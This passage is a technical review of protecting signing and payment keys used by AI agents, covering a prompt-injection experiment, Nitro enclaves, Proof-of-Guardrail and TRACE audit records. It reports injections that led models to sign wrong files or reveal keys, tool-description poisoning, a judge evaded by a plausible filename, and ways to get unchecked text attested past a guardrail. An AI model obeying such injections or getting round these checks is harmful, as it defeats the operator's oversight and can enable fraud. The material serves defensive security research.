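Commitments are also inflexible. Correcting one comma in a contract changes its hash, so somebody has to commit to it again. The prototype holds only one commitment at a time, and each new one replaces the last, so an operator with fifty contracts has to commit to and sign each one before starting the next. Sambrook and Sovio chose this design because they thought a list of approved hashes would leave old entries that an attacker could exploit.

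The Git example also goes beyond what the prototype can do. The signature covers the project's files and the message describing the change, but not the time or the previous version, which the operator can't know in advance. Git's own tools do not recognise such a signature. Because it leaves out the previous version, it would also be valid for the same files at any point in the project's history. A relying party would need some other check to stop an attacker from presenting an old, flawed version as the newest one.

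### Eighteen wrong signatures with the key in the keystore

The main experiment used a standard prompt injection from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks on agents. The researchers hid it in documents and emails that agents had to read during three tasks that each ended with signing a file called contract.txt. Two of the injection's four possible goals were to get a different file signed in place of the contract. The other two were to get another file signed before the task began and to make the agent read out a private key.

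Three tasks and four goals make 12 scenarios. Three models (gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) ran each scenario four times with the full design and four times without it, for 144 attempts each way. In both cases, the models were instructed to follow every request from users and tools, which makes the attacks more likely to succeed than in normal use.

The researchers compared the full design with two other setups. For the signing attacks, they kept the key in the keystore but switched off the other layers. For the key theft, they replaced the keystore with a plain file server that held the key in a file.

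| Attacker's goal | Setup for comparison | Successes there | Successes against the full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a different file | Keystore, other layers off | 16 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Sign another file first | Keystore, other layers off | 2 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Read out the private key | Key in an ordinary file | 8 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| All | Both | 26 of 144 (18.1%) | 0 of 144 |

The most informative result, in the first two rows, is that 18 of 108 attempts (16.7%) obtained a signature on the wrong file when the keystore was the only defence, even though it protected the key throughout. Sambrook and Sovio's baseline of 18.1% combines these attempts with thefts from a file server, so it is not the failure rate of any single system.

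The design explains why no signing or key-theft attack succeeded, and a reader of the code could have predicted these results. In every signing attack, the operator had committed to the right file and the attacker wanted a different one signed, so the hashes could not match. Key theft failed because the agent had no key file to read. Sambrook and Sovio say much the same, and treat the experiment as a check that the software works. They also calculate with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 2.6%, but this assumes that each attempt could have either succeeded or failed.

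Without the design, results varied widely between models. Qwen signed the wrong file in 11 of 24 attempts and never revealed the key, whereas DeepSeek signed the wrong file in 1 of 24 attempts but revealed the key in 6 of 12. Only one of 48 attacks worked on a fourth model, Minimax-M27, and the researchers left it out of the totals because its resistance would have hidden any effect of the design. The failure rate of gpt-oss-120b was 21.7% in an earlier run through a different hosting service and 14.6% in the final run. An operator who relied on a model's resistance would have to retest it after every change of hosting service.

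The design did not prevent legitimate work. The models completed all 20 harmless tasks, counting runs with and without the protection. In a separate test with no model involved, the researchers attacked the sessions directly by reusing old one-time keys, altering tokens, trying to change the recorded request and asking for too many signatures. All 80 attempts failed.

However, the benchmark has only 12 scenarios, all built on one style of injection, and the whole research project cost less than $4 in model fees. The measured attacks targeted contracts and similar files. The paper does not report separate results for signing Git changes, although that is its main example.

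### A substitute called contract_v2_final_approved.txt

An attacker can also hide instructions in the description of a tool, which the agent reads to learn what the tool does. Sambrook and Sovio wrote three such descriptions for their signing tools, each telling the agent to sign a file of the attacker's choice instead of the intended one. Without the other layers, gpt-oss-120b followed the instructions in all nine attempts, DeepSeek in eight of nine, and Qwen in none. When the operator had committed to the contract, no attempt succeeded, because the hash comparison does not depend on where the instruction came from.

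The next test used no commitment. The user asked the agent to go through an inbox and sign what needed signing, and the poisoned description pointed it to a file called appendix_b.txt. The judge approved all 264 signing requests. No wrong signature got through, but only because the policy software required human approval each time and nobody gave it.

To find out what the judge could do alone, the researchers switched off both the commitment and the human approval.

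| User's request | Name of the attacker's file | Wrong signatures without the judge | With the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign contract.txt | appendix_b.txt | 54 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Sign contract.txt | contract_v2_final_approved.txt | 45 of 60 | 44 of 60 |
| Sign whatever needs signing | appendix_b.txt | 19 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The judge appears to succeed in the first row. In the second row, the attacker only chose a more plausible name, and the judge blocked no requests in 60 trials. There were fewer than 60 wrong signatures because the agent did not always follow the injection. In the third row, the user named no document, so the judge had nothing to compare the file with.

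The judge receives the user's request, the name of the tool, the key's handle, the file's name and size, the first part of the file's hash, and a note of whether the session is tainted. It doesn't receive the document or anything the agent wrote. This is a sensible precaution, because it prevents an attacker from using the text of a contract to influence the judge's decision. But it leaves the file name as almost the only evidence of what the agent is about to sign, and an attacker can influence the name. Letting the judge read the document would give it more evidence but would also expose it to prompt injection.

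In another test the judge stopped every attempt to sign a file called budget_leak.txt. That result means little, because the judge had been instructed to block names containing words such as "leak", and an attacker could choose a different name.

Sambrook and Sovio accept the conclusion and state that all their guarantees hold with the judge removed. They keep the judge because each correct block saves a person from an interruption. That benefit disappears when the attacker picks a convincing name, which is when the person most needs help.

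For uncommitted documents, the design therefore gives roughly the protection of a hardware key that asks a human to approve every signature. The experiments did not test how well human approval works, because no humans took part. In the attacks, the approval request timed out, which counts as a refusal. In the harmless tasks, the test software approved requests automatically. A real approver would receive both kinds of request and have to tell them apart. Approvers may also be unable to see what they are signing.

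Real approvers also get tired, and someone who has approved forty requests in a morning may not read the next one. The prototype doesn't limit how many requests an attacker can send them.

### One TPM and an emulator

The injection tests used SoftHSM, a program that imitates a hardware keystore, so that others can repeat the experiment without buying a device. Sambrook and Sovio also connected the system to a real Infineon TPM. This required no code changes, and the system passed their general software tests, but they did not repeat the injection tests with the TPM.

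Using an emulator instead of a real TPM hardly matters for the signing attacks, since the policy software compares the hashes before the request reaches the keystore. It matters more for key theft, because an emulator's key is still in the computer's own storage and memory. The experiment shows that none of the agent's tools would reveal the key, but it doesn't test whether malware like that in the OpenClaw theft could find it. With a real TPM, the chip would protect the key, and the evidence for that protection would have to come from other people's attempts to break the chip.

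The TPM was also slow. A signature took about 350 milliseconds, compared with 10 on the emulator, and the judge added about a second in both cases. With 20 agents sharing the TPM, 67 of 100 signing requests failed because the agents' five-minute sessions expired while requests were queued. The system is at least fail-secure in the sense used by Lampson and colleagues, since it lost legitimate signatures but produced no wrong ones. The judge was also a bottleneck, since it ran on one graphics card and handled fewer than one request a second however many agents were waiting. Sambrook and Sovio recommend the design for occasional, valuable signatures such as software releases, but not for services that sign constantly.

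### What the design still trusts

Much of this arrangement has to be trusted, but the key and the agent need the least trust. A mistaken or hijacked agent cannot cause a wrong signature on a committed document, and nobody can copy a key out of a sound device.

The operating system is on the list because Sambrook and Sovio exclude a compromised kernel from their threat model, along with physical and timing attacks on the keystore. Someone who controls the kernel can alter the policy software in memory or send their own requests to the keystore. That exclusion is harder to accept now that AI models have taken over a simulated company network in the AISI test.

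The policy software is trusted too, including the list that matches the agent's handles to the keys in the device. An attacker who tampered with that list might get a request for a minor key signed with an important one. The software also records what was signed, but the prototype writes this record to an ordinary log that an intruder could edit.

The trusted computing base also includes the operator's setup. The operator has to commit to the right document before the agent reads anything, and leave on the rule that sends uncommitted requests to a person. The hash doesn't show whether the document is safe. If a developer approves a patch with a security flaw, the system will sign that exact patch with the flaw still in it.

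Some protections depend on which tools the operator gives the agent. Fetching a web page taints the session, but opening a local file does not, on the assumption that the operator controls local files. An agent that can write files could save a web page to disk and reopen it with the taint gone. The prototype prevents this by giving the agent no tool for writing files, but a coding agent can hardly work without one. The other rules would limit the harm while they were on, because the document would still have to match a commitment or go to a person.

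The easiest condition to forget is that the keystore must be the only route to the key. Developers often set up OpenSSH, a standard login and signing program, to use a hardware key directly. Sambrook and Sovio show how to do this with their keystore but warn against doing it with the agent's key. If the agent can run commands on a machine set up this way, it can commit a change in Git and get it signed without passing through any of the first four layers. Anderson's requirement that nothing bypass the check therefore depends on a few lines in a configuration file. Sambrook and Sovio tell operators to use separate keys for people and agents, and not to set up direct access on any machine the agent can reach.

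Malware on the same machine could also look for such a route. The program hidden in Nx searched its victims' files for anything that resembled a credential, and a keystore's PIN is one. With the PIN and access to the device, malware could request signatures for as long as it kept running, much as the Resolv attackers did through a cloud account. The keystore would sign whatever the malware sent, because a PKCS#11 login verifies only that the caller knows the PIN, not which program is calling.

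## Releasing keys only to measured software with AWS Nitro Enclaves

Attested key release checks the calling program, which a PIN login does not. A key service releases a secret only to software whose measurement its policy accepts. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers this by linking its KMS to Nitro Enclaves, its own kind of TEE. In the invoice example, the company could put its policy service and its payment key in an enclave and leave the agent outside. Only the approved version of the policy service could then use the key, so the key's security would depend heavily on who can approve a version.

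### A sealed machine inside a rented server

A Nitro enclave is a virtual machine that takes over some of the memory and processor cores of a rented server, which AWS calls the parent instance. According to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, the enclave has no permanent storage or outside network, and nobody can log in to it. It can communicate only with its parent, through a local socket. The Nitro hypervisor, the AWS software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones, prevents even the parent's administrators from accessing the enclave's memory.

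Programs inside the enclave have no such protection from each other. Trail of Bits, a security firm that sells reviews of these systems, recommends treating a breach of any component as a breach of the whole enclave in the attack surface post of its series *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024). This is a good reason to keep the agent out. If it shared an enclave with the key, a prompt injection might get it to read the key with its own tools.

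### How the enclave gets the key

AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* and related pages of its documentation describe the process. For the invoice company, it would go like this:

1. A developer packages the policy service and runs AWS's build tool, which adds a Linux kernel and start-up files and produces a single image file.
2. The tool prints the image's measurements.
3. The company encrypts the private payment key under a key held in KMS and stores the result.
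4. An administrator writes the expected measurement into the access policy of the KMS key.
5. The parent starts the enclave. The hypervisor loads the image and measures it.
6. The policy service creates a temporary key pair and gets an attestation document from the hypervisor. The document contains the measurements and the temporary public key, and AWS's signature covers both.
7. The policy service sends KMS the document and the encrypted payment key.
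8. KMS checks the signature, the measurements and the document's age, which can be five minutes at most. It then decrypts the payment key and encrypts it again with the temporary public key.

Only the enclave has the matching temporary private key, so the parent can carry the reply but cannot read it. According to AWS, the reply field that normally holds the unencrypted key is empty.

A simplified version of the rule from the fourth step looks like this:

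```
"Effect": "Allow",
"Principal": "role/invoice-signer",
"Action": "kms:Decrypt",
"Condition": {
  "StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
    "kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR0": "3f9a...c27e"
  }
}
```

The policy allows callers with the role "invoice-signer" to decrypt with this key, but only from an enclave whose PCR0 measurement matches the listed value. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* confirms that KMS refuses a request without a valid attestation document. A thief who steals the role's credentials but runs other software therefore cannot decrypt with the key.

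A policy can use any of six standard measurements:

| Measurement | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| PCR0 | The whole image |
| PCR1 | The kernel and start-up files |
| PCR2 | The application |
| PCR3 | The access role of the parent server |
| PCR4 | The individual parent server |
| PCR8 | The certificate that signed the image |

The post on images, Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), gives the formula for the first:

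PCR0 = *H*(*z* ‖ *H*(kernel ‖ command line ‖ start-up files ‖ application files))

Here *H* is the hash function SHA-384 and *z* is 48 zero bytes. Because nothing marks where one part ends and the next begins, moving bytes from the start of the application files to the end of the start-up files leaves PCR0 unchanged. Trail of Bits knew of no way to exploit this but advises checking PCR1 and PCR2 as well.

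A more practical weakness is that nothing ties the attestation document to the rest of the KMS request, so an attacker who controls the parent can attach it to their own requests until it expires. They can't read the replies, but they can encrypt their own data with the temporary public key and pass it to the enclave as if it came from KMS. In the invoice example, a false supplier list could redirect payments, though a false payment key would do little harm because the bank would reject its signatures. To prevent such forgeries, Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026) recommends that the enclave open its own encrypted connection to KMS, with Amazon's certificate built into the image.

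### Signing with a key that has left the HSM

AWS lists five operations for which KMS accepts attestation: Decrypt, DeriveSharedSecret, GenerateDataKey, GenerateDataKeyPair and GenerateRandom. Sign isn't one of them, so if the company keeps its payment key in KMS and has KMS do the signing, as Resolv did, it can't make the signature depend on which software requested it.

An enclave therefore has to do the signing itself. In a design AWS published for blockchain payments, the parent fetches the encrypted private key from storage and passes it to the enclave with the signing request. The enclave calls KMS to decrypt the key, signs the transaction and deletes the decrypted copy.

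Someone who encrypts an existing key has had it in readable form and could have kept a copy. With GenerateDataKeyPair, KMS creates the key pair and returns one copy of the private key encrypted for the enclave and another encrypted under the KMS key for storage, so no employee handles the readable key.

The arrangement lacks some of the protection an HSM offers. The private key is in ordinary memory while the enclave uses it, and a bug in the policy service could leak it. KMS logs decryptions of the key but not the signatures made with it. If the enclave decrypts the key once for every payment, the company can check the number of log entries against the number of payments, but if the enclave keeps the key in memory, one entry could cover thousands of signatures.

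### A supplier list that arrives from outside

The agent normally sends its payment request through the parent to the policy service in the enclave, which both checks the request and signs the order. Neither a misled agent nor an intruder on the parent can get the service to sign an order that the rules forbid.

The $5,000 limit can be part of the image, but the supplier list changes too often for that. The list has to come from outside the image, so the policy service needs to verify who wrote it. Encrypting the list under the KMS key doesn't prove who wrote it, because KMS doesn't accept attestation for its Encrypt operation. Trail of Bits warns that an attacker with permission to call Encrypt can give the enclave any content they like. It would be better for the purchasing manager to sign the list with a separate key and for the image to contain the matching public key.

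A correctly signed list can still be out of date. The enclave loses its data whenever it stops, so its records have to be kept in storage that the parent can reach. If the company removes a fraudulent supplier on Monday, an intruder on the parent can restart the enclave on Tuesday and supply last week's list, which still has a valid signature. The intruder could also reset a monthly spending limit by supplying an old spending record. To prevent this, the company needs a service outside the parent's control that keeps the latest version number, and that service becomes part of the trusted computing base.

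Two companies that manage digital-currency keys have described similar systems in posts written with AWS. Coinbase's signer runs in an enclave and checks the destination and amount of each transaction against the customer's rules. KMS lets only the measured image use its keys. AWS reports that creating a wallet or signing typically takes under 200 milliseconds.

Coinbase built its signer on a modified copy of an AWS library written in C. Trail of Bits advises against using the original library because it found flaws that let the parent attack the enclave. Coinbase's copy may not have the same flaws.

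Turnkey puts the policy engine and the signer in separate enclaves, and the signer acts only on decisions the policy engine has signed. Some of its customers use it for AI agents. AWS and Turnkey claim in their post that even a fully compromised agent can't move funds outside the policy. That is plausible if the policy engine is sound, but the policy would still allow payment of a false $4,800 invoice in a listed supplier's name.

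### The administrators who can still reach the key

With a strict PCR0 rule in place, access to the payment key looks roughly like this:

| Person | Access to the payment key |
|---|---|
| Administrator of the parent server | None, but they can stop the enclave |
| Thief with the role's credentials | None |
| Developer running an altered policy service | None, because the measurement differs |
| Administrator of the KMS key | Can remove the condition |
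| Administrator of the AWS account | Can usually give themselves permission |
| AWS staff | Possible in principle |

AWS's *Default key policy* warns that key administrators, who start with no permission to use a key, can give themselves that permission by changing the key's policy or creating a grant, which is a separate permission on a single key.

The default policy also lets the account grant every permission on the key through its general access rules. Trail of Bits shows a key policy that combines this default statement with a strict PCR0 rule. Any role with suitable general permissions can then decrypt without attestation, even though the policy appears to limit the key to the enclave and the account's root user. In Authenticated Workflows, a call must satisfy every policy, whereas in AWS one rule that allows a request is enough unless another rule explicitly denies it.

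The Resolv attackers rewrote a key's access policy. Doing the same here would cause more damage because the payment key can leave KMS. An intruder who removed the PCR0 condition and found the encrypted payment key in storage could have KMS decrypt it and keep a copy. That copy would still work after the company restored the policy or replaced the KMS key, so the company would have to replace the payment key itself.

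A company can deny everyone, including itself, permission to change the key policy, though it would also have to block new grants. The enclave can check the policy against a known hash before it uses the key. But AWS Support can restore access to a key that nobody can manage, and Trail of Bits doesn't know how AWS verifies such requests. Trail of Bits also knows of no public log that would show outsiders when a key policy has changed. A bank that checks the enclave's attestation therefore learns which policy service is running, but not whether an administrator has another way to get the key.

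### Approving a new release

Locking the key policy also makes it very hard to fix bugs. Any change to the policy service changes PCR0, and KMS then won't release keys to the new version until someone updates the key policy. Anyone with permission to update it can also admit a malicious version.

Alternatively, the key policy can check PCR8, the hash of the certificate that signed the image. Developers can then sign each new release without changing the key policy, and far fewer people need permission to edit the policy. AWS recommends combining PCR8 with PCR3 for flexibility, while Trail of Bits treats PCR0 as the normal choice and PCR8 as an option. However, anyone who steals the release-signing key can then sign a policy service that approves everything, or one that prints the payment key.

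PCR8 also doesn't distinguish old releases from new ones. If version 3 had a flaw that version 4 fixed, an intruder on the parent could start version 3 and KMS would accept it. Certificates that expire quickly reduce this risk, because an enclave won't start from an image whose certificate has expired. But a new certificate has a new hash, so each renewal requires changing the key policy. The example certificate in AWS's documentation lasts 20 days.

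The release-signing key must also be kept safe. AWS used to tell users to put it on the parent server, and in 2024 Trail of Bits recommended signing on an offline machine instead. AWS now also supports signing images with a key in KMS. KMS can't require attestation for signatures, so an ordinary access policy protects that key, as one did at Resolv.

Turnkey splits a master secret that the enclave needs among several operators. For a new release, each operator builds the software independently and compares the result with the measurement in the running enclave's attestation document. Operators submit their shares only if the two match, and the enclave starts work once it has enough shares. Turnkey therefore doesn't depend on one person or one release key to approve a release, but a restart outside working hours may have to wait for several operators.

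### Rebuilding the software to check a measurement

The operators' comparison works only if everyone who builds the same source code gets the same file. Builds often produce different files because they include timestamps, list files in varying order or download the newest version of a component. AWS's *Establishing verifiable security*, written with the digital-asset company Fireblocks, shows how to remove these differences. Developers specify the exact version of every component, identify the base system by its hash and set all timestamps to a fixed value. The measurement still differs between Intel-type and Arm processors, so a checker has to build for the type the enclave runs on.

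Without a reproducible build, the administrator who updates the key policy can only copy the measurement from the build machine's output. If an attacker has taken over that machine, as the Resolv attackers took over a build system, the administrator approves the attacker's version. If the build were reproducible, a second person could build the software on another machine and see that the hashes don't match.

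AWS's tools made this harder in early 2024. Each enclave image included a start-up program and a driver that AWS had already compiled. Trail of Bits compared the copies installed on an AWS server, the copies in AWS's public code repository and copies it built from the source code. For both components, all three hashes differed. Users therefore had to trust AWS's versions or examine the compiled code, although the mismatch isn't evidence of tampering. Turnkey builds its own small operating system, using tools that it compiles step by step from a 181-byte starting program so that it doesn't have to trust a ready-made compiler.

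### AWS or a chip maker behind the attestation

AWS signs the attestations for Nitro Enclaves and also runs the machines, so a malicious or compromised AWS could fake both an enclave and its attestation. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX are processor features that protect an entire virtual machine, and their attestations depend on the chip maker.

| | Nitro Enclaves | SEV-SNP or TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Signer of the attestation | AWS | A key on the machine that AMD or Intel has certified |
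| Protection from the host | AWS's hypervisor and hardware | The processor, which encrypts the memory |
| Operator of the machine | AWS | Any cloud provider, or the company itself |
| Who could fake an attestation | AWS | The chip maker, or anyone who extracts a machine's attestation key |

Because these roles are split, a cloud provider's administrators can't fake an attestation just by controlling the host's software. Someone with physical access to the server may be able to, since researchers have extracted attestation keys that way. AWS is responsible for Nitro's physical security, and customers can't inspect it.

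For a company that uses AWS KMS, a chip maker's attestation would add another party to trust without removing AWS, which could still decrypt the payment key. KMS accepts attestation documents only from AWS's own enclaves or virtual TPM, so the company would have to keep the key with another service to use the chip maker's attestation. Distrust, a security company, is developing an enclave operating system that would use several roots of trust at once, but its proof of concept runs only on Nitro.

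### Confidential Containers and key brokers

Confidential Containers is an open-source project that brings attested key release to Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design based on it, in which each pod (a group of programs that Kubernetes runs together) gets its own small virtual machine inside a TEE. The designers treat the host's operating system, its hypervisor and the cloud provider as untrusted.

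When a program needs a key, a helper inside the virtual machine collects evidence about the hardware and software and sends it to a key broker service outside. The broker releases the key into protected memory only after the evidence passes verification. In the scheme of Birkholz and colleagues, the broker is the relying party. The broker does the job that KMS does for Nitro, so whoever sets its release policy has the power of a KMS key administrator.

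NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the chips that run the model, can keep data encrypted in use, and the verification can then cover the GPU as well as the main processor. NVIDIA designed this mainly for companies that want to run a model on someone else's machines without exposing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A company that relies on it must also trust NVIDIA, in addition to the maker of the main processor. The policy service in the invoice example doesn't need a GPU, but if the company also ran its agent's model on a GPU with this protection, the cloud provider could not read the invoices.

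The hardware can also measure too large a unit. Confidential AI, a company that sells a version of Kubernetes for TEEs, protects a whole machine instead of each pod. Its paper *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that an attestation covers only software present at launch, whereas Kubernetes starts its containers later. Two pods on one machine therefore have the same attestation. If the agent and the policy service shared such a machine, the agent could request the payment key, and a broker that checked only the launch measurement would release it. Confidential AI had to add a separate way to identify each program.

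*Securing the Agentic Future*, by the Confidential Computing Consortium (an industry group), proposes applying this method to agents themselves, giving them temporary identities based on attestation instead of fixed API keys. It also calls for a common attestation format across AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA. A thief would have less time to use temporary credentials, but an agent with the right measurement could still obey a prompt injection.

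### Flaws, side channels and stopped machines

NVIDIA says that Confidential Containers does not protect against application flaws, and Trail of Bits makes the same point about Nitro. If the policy service misreads "4.800" as a smaller number, or has a memory bug that an attacker can trigger with a crafted request, KMS will still release the payment key to the service. NVIDIA also leaves securing network connections and external storage to the application's developers.

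Side channels are a further risk. An attacker on the parent can time the enclave's responses precisely, so the signing code should take the same time whatever the key is. The parent and the enclave may also share a processor cache, and patterns in its use can reveal secrets. Trail of Bits considers it debatable whether this attack is practical on Nitro. A company can avoid sharing the cache by giving the enclave a whole group of processor cores with its own cache, but this is expensive.

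Neither design guarantees that the service will keep running. The parent's administrator can stop a Nitro enclave at any time, and the operator of a Kubernetes cluster can refuse to start a pod. Deleting the KMS key makes the stored payment key permanently unreadable. These failures only block payments, but a company that must pay its suppliers on time will want another way to sign. If it keeps a backup key in an administrator's drawer, anyone who gets that key could sign payments without the enclave.

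## Proof-of-Guardrail and what attestation leaves unproved

Someone who uses another person's agent could check an enclave's attestation before acting on the agent's reply, just as a key service can check one before releasing a key. Suppose the company in the invoice example replaces its own agent with a bookkeeping agent rented from an outside developer. The developer advertises that the agent has a guardrail, a filter that examines its inputs, tool calls and replies and blocks the harmful ones. The company can't see whether the guardrail runs. The developer won't reveal the agent's prompts because competitors could copy them, and the two sides may not know an auditor they both trust.

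Jin, Duan and colleagues at the company Sahara AI and the University of Southern California designed a system for this situation, described in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (March 2026). The system gives the user cryptographic proof that a particular public guardrail ran before a particular reply, while keeping the agent private.

### A public filter around a private agent

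The developer puts the guardrail in a wrapper program, whose source code is public, and starts the wrapper in an enclave. The enclave's platform measures the wrapper as it loads. The developer loads the private agent only after this, so the measurement *m* covers the wrapper and the guardrail but not the agent. The agent is deliberately left out because users couldn't compute the correct hash of an agent they aren't allowed to see.

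When a user sends a message *x*, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and gets a reply *r*. It then requests an attestation document that contains *m* and a hash of the exchange:

*d* = Hash(*x*, *r*)

Jin and colleagues built their version on AWS Nitro Enclaves, so AWS's key signs the document. The user makes three checks:

1. The signature leads back to AWS's published certificate.
2. *m* equals the measurement that the user computed from the wrapper's public code.
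3. The hash of the message they sent and the reply they received equals *d*.

A forged document fails the first check, a weakened guardrail fails the second, and an altered reply fails the third. The third check is useful only if the second passes, because a different program could put any hash in the document. The user can rely on *d* only because the wrapper's code shows that it hashes the real message and reply.

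The test version ran OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its model. A small server inside the enclave sat between OpenClaw and the model. OpenClaw had no other model to call, so every input, tool call and reply passed through the guardrail on that server. In a demonstration on Telegram, a user asked for an attested answer on whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched digital token. The agent advised against it and supplied the document.

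The Telegram version leaves the user's message out of the hash, so a dishonest developer could obtain an attestation for "Yes, that is safe" as the answer to a harmless question, then show it to someone who had asked about a dangerous investment. This was not a problem in the demonstration because the reply mentioned the token by name. The agent's reply also included the line "tee_verified: true", but any chatbot can print that, so only the three checks count as evidence.

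### Tampering tests, delay and cost

To test the system, Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a random byte of the attestation document 100 times, and the reply 100 times. Verification failed every time, as it should. Hashes and signatures are designed to catch such changes, so the tests mainly show that the software uses them correctly. None of the tests attacked an intact wrapper through the agent, which is what a clever developer would try.

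Proof-of-Guardrail also reports timings for the system with two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 is a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki is a program that checks factual claims by searching the web.

| Task | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Writing the reply, safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
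| Writing the reply, factual test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Jin and colleagues report an average increase of 34%, which matches the average of the two safety-test rows. The average across all four rows is 30%. Producing an attestation takes another 98 milliseconds, and checking one takes about 5. These delays wouldn't bother someone chatting with a bot, and users willing to wait 16 seconds for a fact check would probably accept 20.

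The server with the enclave cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that can run OpenClaw. That is about $140 a month instead of $8. The enclave has to hold its whole system in memory, so it needs a larger machine. The added cost would be smaller for a developer who already rents a large server.

### A guardrail model outside the enclave

GPT-5.1 ran on outside servers, which the attestation did not cover. This gap matters less because the guardrail is supposed to check whatever the model writes. The wrapper's public code also shows which model it requests, although it can't confirm which model the provider ran.

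Llama Guard also ran outside the enclave, which matters much more. Jin and colleagues called it through OpenRouter, a service that gives programs access to many companies' models. The enclave held the code that sent text to Llama Guard and acted on the answer, but the model itself ran on someone else's machine. If the host replaced Llama Guard with a model that answers "safe" to everything, *m* would stay the same and all three of the user's checks would pass.

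Jin and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether to trust these outside services. They suggest that the wrapper could accept only a particular server certificate, which would prove that it had reached the genuine service but not which model the service used. The trusted computing base for the guarantee "Llama Guard checked this reply" therefore includes AWS, the wrapper, OpenRouter and the model's host.

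Llama Guard 3 has only eight billion parameters, so a developer could run it in a TEE with a protected GPU, though this would cost more. A fixed-rule guardrail would avoid the problem because it can run inside the measured image without calling a model.

### An unmeasured agent inside the enclave

The payment design in the last section kept the agent outside the enclave because programs inside an enclave are not protected from each other. Proof-of-Guardrail puts the agent in the same enclave as the guardrail meant to restrain it. Jin and colleagues warn that a flaw in the wrapper could let the agent run arbitrary commands in the enclave and bypass the guardrail. This would not change the measurement, because the hypervisor took it before the agent was loaded.

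An agent that could run commands might also misuse the attestation server, the program in the enclave that requests attestation documents. The server accepts any text its caller supplies. Normally that text comes from the model and has already passed the guardrail, but a hidden program could send text that the guardrail had not checked and get a genuine attestation for it.

Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer supply only prompts, not executable code. This would remove the easiest attacks. But OpenClaw can run commands itself, and the developer could use a private prompt to make it do so. The guardrail would receive the command and would have to classify it as an attack. Llama Guard was designed to judge conversations, so it might well fail to flag a command that changes a settings file.

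### Why a reply can pass every check and still be harmful

Even if the wrapper had no flaws, the guardrail would make mistakes. On ToxicChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, Llama Guard found 54% of the unsafe examples (its recall), and 59% of the examples it flagged were really unsafe (its precision). The usual combined score is

F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56

where a perfect filter would score 1. Out of 100 unsafe examples, 46 would get through, and each could carry a valid attestation. Loki caught 81% of false statements but also rejected 39% of true ones.

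A malicious developer can also search for such mistakes deliberately. The guardrail has to be public so that users can check its measurement. The developer can therefore download it, try thousands of phrasings in private, and write a prompt that makes the agent use the ones that pass. A financial news agent could then give false advice with a valid proof attached. Jin and colleagues therefore insist that nobody should advertise their system as proof of safety. They recommend that users demand proof of a guardrail that researchers have tested and recognised as good practice. Most users would have to rely on the community's opinion of which guardrails qualify.

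Their distinction between execution and safety can be written as an argument with two premises:

(the wrapper produced *r*) and (every reply the wrapper can produce is safe) implies (*r* is safe)

Attestation supports only the first premise. Someone has to study the program to establish the second, and how much they can establish depends on the kind of program. Suppose the measured program is the policy service from the invoice example, and "safe" means that no order exceeds $5,000. A competent reader can confirm the second premise from the code, and attestation then gives the bank nearly everything it wants to know about the limit. With Llama Guard, the second premise is false, and the best anyone can offer is an error rate on a test set that the developer may have studied.

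Attestation also doesn't show what a program will do after it is measured, or record what it did. *RATS and Behavioral Evidence* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF in July, separates evidence about a system's software from evidence about its behaviour. Showing what the system did would require a tamper-evident log of its actions.

### What a TRACE record binds together

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a proposed standard format for such logs. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation in August (Linux Foundation, 2026). AgenTrust's *TRACE*, from the open-source project that maintains the format, gives a sample record for a payments agent. The table lists the record's main entries and what a reader has to rely on for each.

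| Entry | Value in the sample | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and measurement | AMD SEV-SNP and a hash | The chip's signed report |
| Policy | A hash, and the mode "enforce" | The software that loaded the policy |
| Tool calls | A hash, and a count of three | The log kept by that software |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a hash of its weights | Whoever supplied the values |
| Data class | "confidential" | Whoever labelled the data |
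| Build | The build tool, and a hash | The build service |
| Appraisal | "affirming" | The verifier that checked the evidence |

The record also contains the agent's identity, the time of issue, a link to a public registry and the public key for checking the record. One signature covers the whole record, but it doesn't prove that any entry is true. The sample's time of issue works out as 23 June 2025, while its registry link is dated 23 June 2026. The mismatch is presumably a slip, but a record containing it could still have a valid signature.

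The model entry has the same weakness as Proof-of-Guardrail. Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its Claude models, so software on a customer's machine can't compute their hash and can only copy a value that someone else provides. If an open-weight model ran inside the TEE, measured software could compute the hash itself, and the entry would be much stronger evidence of which model ran.

### What the chip signs and what the software reports

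cMCP is available software that produces these records, acting as a gateway between an agent and its tools. According to AgenTrust's *cMCP*, the agent sends each tool call to the gateway, which checks the call against written rules and then allows it, blocks it or removes part of it. The gateway can run in a TEE.

On AMD and Intel processors, the chip's report contains a measurement of what the machine loaded at launch and a field that software fills in before the chip signs the report. When the gateway starts, it hashes its own code, rules and settings and puts the result in that field. A dishonest gateway could put an honest gateway's hash there, and the chip would sign it. The hash is therefore reliable only if the launch measurement covers the gateway or other software that measures the gateway before starting it. Relying on the hash requires checking the launch measurement, but the gateway's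 settings make it optional to specify the expected value.

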